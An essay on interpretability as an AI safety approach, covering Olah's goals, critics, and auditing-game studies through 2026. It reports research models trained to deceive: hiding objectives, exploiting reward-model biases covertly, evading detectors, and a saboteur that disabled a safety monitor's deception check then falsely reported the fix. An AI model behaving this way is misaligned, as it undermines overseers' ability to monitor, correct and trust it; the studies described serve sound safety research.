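Engineers mostly improve neural networks by trying things and keeping what works. Olah hoped that better tools would help them understand why a design works, and therefore how it might fail, so that they could design networks deliberately.

Olah also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger one. After seeing a bridge whose builders analyzed its structure, they would notice when an analysis was missing. Likewise, if developers usually understood part of their models, the parts they didn't understand might start to look alarming. To reach that understanding, Olah wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits in living things. He also thought the work would appeal to researchers who couldn't afford to train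 the largest models.

The plan assumes that deliberate design can compete with trial and error. If it can, it will probably speed up AI progress. Olah accepted this risk because he reasoned that understanding would speed up progress only if it led to better models than automated search did, and in that case the field would also move toward methods that help with alignment. Otherwise, researchers could still use their tools for audits.

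There could also be a dangerous middle range of understanding, where people know enough to build AGI but not enough to make it safe. The safety researcher Rohin Shah thought this worry relied on too many assumptions. In almost every field of engineering, people make things that do what they want by understanding how those things work, and Shah saw no strong reason to expect AI to be different.

Olah thought the middle range was still far off. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detects three-dimensional curvature, and concluded that adding neurons there might improve how the network handled curved surfaces. Meanwhile, other researchers had simply added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah's best example of interpretability improving a model was a way to avoid checkerboard patterns in generated images. This method made models do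 what their designers intended but did little for their scores on standard tests.

This is reassuring about 2019 but less so about the long run. Olah had asked respected machine learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted it to show them how to improve their models. So the field would probably adopt these tools widely just as they began to accelerate AI.

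### Feedback on a model's reasoning

Training normally rewards a model for its outputs. If developers could see how a model reached an answer, they could also reward it for reaching the answer in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had suggested this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), but had also warned that optimizing a model to look right in their interface might "lead to the model fooling us".

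A tool may stop being reliable once developers use it to train models. Suppose developers train 100 models, 10 of which are deceptive, and their tool correctly flags 8 of those 10. If they discard the flagged models, 2 of the remaining 92 are deceptive, or about 2 percent. If they instead retrain the flagged models until the tool no longer flags them, half might become honest while the other half learn to hide their deception. In that case, 6 of the 100 models are deceptive, and the tool detects none of them.

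Hubinger thought training a model to be transparent was worth the risk because it could steer the process away from unreadable models. Olah tended to favor keeping interpretability tools as an independent check. An OpenAI project called model diffing could serve either purpose. It compared different models, or versions of the same model during training, to find which concepts had changed.

Dai's more practical objection was that having people read an enormous program and then nudge a training process toward a better one seemed a very inefficient way to write software.

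Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since taken up both deliberate design and feedback on a model's internal computations under the name "intentional design". In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026), two Goodfire researchers presented an early method for reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that language models make up. The method applies probes to the model's activations and uses the results in reinforcement learning. The researchers also discussed the concern that a model might learn to produce good probe results without becoming more truthful.

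### A microscope instead of an agent

The last and most unusual idea was that people could train a model only to make predictions, study what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Nick Cammarata coined the name "microscope AI" for such a system. The alternative was to build agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world to achieve goals, and Olah thought the safety community had accepted too readily that people would do so.

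People learn from a microscope AI by examining its internals rather than reading its outputs, as they would with a system that answers questions. With a simple house-price model, for example, someone could read from the formula how much each extra square meter adds, instead of asking what a particular house is worth. Olah's example was Google Translate, which gives people translations, whereas a microscope would give them everything the program has implicitly learned about languages.

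The idea depends on very good interpretability tools and on a prediction model being safer than an agent. Olah believed that agents trained by reinforcement learning can go wrong in many more ways. A prediction model that isn't working out the consequences of its outputs also has no reason to manipulate anyone. But nobody had shown that training a very capable prediction model would always produce such a model, and one with its own goals might still endanger the people examining it.

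Olah conceded that microscopes would probably lose out to agents, which are more useful, so he mostly bet on the other three approaches. Microscopes might still be an option if the whole field changed direction, or if the leading group of AI developers was far enough ahead of its rivals to wait. Neither has happened, and agents are now among the main products of AI companies.

### Can partial transparency make a system secure?

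Ben Pace objected more generally in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that a tool that makes an AI system a little easier to understand might not make it any more secure. Most badly made machines just break, but a badly made AI much more intelligent than people might look for weaknesses in its safeguards and hide them until it could exploit them all at once. Its developers would therefore need to think like security experts.

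Pace compared the situation to a prison where inmates do maintenance work. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can get more useful work done there by rewarding good work and punishing bad behavior. But inmates who were planning to dig a tunnel in block 17 will now dig it in block 18. Similarly, if researchers can recognize some kinds of harmful reasoning in a network, that reasoning may turn up in a form they can't recognize.

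Shah replied that such a powerful adversary may never exist. Developers might align a system slightly more capable than people, use it to help design the next one, and continue in small steps. People might also become more capable along with their AI systems, or agree not to build the most dangerous kinds. The purpose of a detector would then be to keep an adversary from arising. It would have to be very reliable, but it wouldn't have to outwit an opponent far more intelligent than its makers.

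Pace's analogy applies best to tools that developers use during training, because training then rewards whatever the tools miss. It is less convincing for an audit with tools the model has never encountered, because inmates can move their tunnel only if they know or can guess which block the guards are watching. Partial transparency could therefore make AI systems of limited ability considerably safer but offer little protection against one that understood how its auditors worked.

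Shah's and Hubinger's arguments both depended on AI improving gradually. If it does, researchers can practice on systems that are almost as capable as the next ones, and a problem they miss may show up before it is catastrophic. Shah said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. Dai pointed out that even if progress is gradual, researchers might notice that an AI is misaligned without knowing how to align it. A company that found a problem it couldn't fix would have to hold back its product while its competitors released theirs. Shah agreed that this could happen but considered it a problem of coordination between people, which interpretability was not meant to solve.

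### Goalposts and aesthetics

Olah thought it reasonable to doubt that success with image networks would carry over to other kinds of model, and he could imagine the research stalling. But people once had similar doubts about vision models. He argued that critics who respond to every success by naming a harder case risk misjudging how tractable the problem is.

The complaint is fair when applied to anyone who had said that vision models would stay unreadable. It is less fair when applied to people like Pace, whose standard has not changed: they wanted to know whether the understanding would ever be complete enough to rely on.

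Olah also admitted that aesthetics probably moved him more than optimism did. He found each year's partial answers beautiful, and thought this was normal early in a science. That is a fine reason to do research, but it makes his persistence poor evidence that he expected the research to make AI safe.

### Later critics and a defense

Interpretability became one of the most popular topics in AI safety, which brought more criticism. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which examined the field's proposed benefits one by one. Segerie argued that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach, that other methods looked more promising for most other goals, and that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability.

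Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation a person could grasp. They cited years of well-funded work with few practical results, including Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. They recommended starting from large-scale patterns in a network's activations instead of from neurons and circuits.

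Olah had never promised a short explanation, and no single person knows the whole Linux kernel either. But the Linux comparison also shows a weakness in his position. Programmers organized the kernel so that people could work on one part without understanding the rest. Nobody has done that for a neural network, so researchers have to hope that training produces a similar organization. It sometimes seems to, as in the symmetries among curve detectors, but superposition suggests that it often doesn't.

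Amodei had published a defense in April 2025, a few weeks before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. He argued that behavior is unreliable evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would also deceive the people testing it. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would show tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as flaws that let users get around a model's restrictions. He also noted that the law requires lenders to explain some decisions, such as those on mortgages, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain.

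Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this stage within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the tools could well arrive too late. He therefore called for more research, for rules requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and for limits on chip exports to China, which might give democratic countries a lead they could use to work on safety. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

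The essay makes a good case that such a scan would be valuable, but its case that researchers can build one rests mostly on the field's recent speed. Anthropic had found only 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at most 3 percent of the billion or more concepts that Amodei estimated even a small model may contain.

### The auditing game on a language model

In 2021 Hubinger proposed playing the auditing game on language models, with an attacker who plants a problem, an auditor who looks for it and a judge who scores the result. Sam Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

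A red team gave a language model a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and reward models have biases. The red team trained its model to exploit such biases whenever it could and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four blue teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team that failed had access to neither the training data nor the model's weights, so its failure doesn't show how much each kind of access mattered. Amodei reported that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

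This was an impressive result for auditing, but it only partly tested what Olah had hoped for in 2019. The auditor in the original game had only the network and interpretability tools. The winning teams in 2025 could also search the training data, which contained traces of the objective because people had deliberately put it there. The setup was realistic in that a company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but an objective that arose by accident might not leave traces that are as easy to find.

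With only four teams, it was hard to tell which tools had led to success, and no one could play the game twice, because they would already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic got around this by having AI agents play. A single agent tended to fixate on its first idea and found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than on a new problem.

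A much larger test was less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a language model. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior correctly.

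| Tools | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus having the model write many messages as the user | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus writing the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3 |

The three best methods use another AI to write a wide variety of prompts, and they get the model to produce text in ways that its training against confessions may not have covered. None of them uses the model's internals. The only method in the table that does, adjusting the activations, made the agent worse. Other tools that use the internals did better on some models. On one group of models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Sparse autoencoders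 gave little benefit on any group.

In the 2025 study, Marks and colleagues had also used documents to teach their model about the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained this way were the easiest to audit, and that interpretability tools lost their advantage on models that were harder to audit. The tools may therefore have looked more useful in 2025 than they would be against a problem with a different origin.

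The tools may also be more useful than this test suggests. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and it sometimes ignored useful evidence or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. An expert with more time could probably learn more from the same autoencoder. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

### Audits before release in 2026

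Anthropic now audits new models before releasing them, as Olah had suggested in 2019, but the audits rely heavily on the models' behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of this process with another blind game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashed safety monitor, disabled its check for deception and then reported that the problem was fixed.

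An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur. The agent's own reports and scores had exposed only one of the three, because averaging obscured clear evidence from single conversations. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, so the game provides little evidence about the deceptive models that worried Olah's critics. The auditor also worked from records of what the models had said and done, without examining their activations.

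Interpretability plays a supporting role in some of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company searched Claude Mythos's activations for signs that the model knew it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. The researchers then suppressed those activations to see whether the model's behavior changed. This addresses a weakness of behavioral tests, since a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test.

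The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes another use. Anthropic reported that when the model took reckless actions, its activations indicated that it recognized them as transgressive at the time. This would be hard to tell from an honest mistake by behavior alone. The difference matters because a model that doesn't know an action is forbidden needs clearer instructions, while one that knows and acts anyway needs different training.

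Such findings help developers understand a problem they have already seen, which is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving its models.
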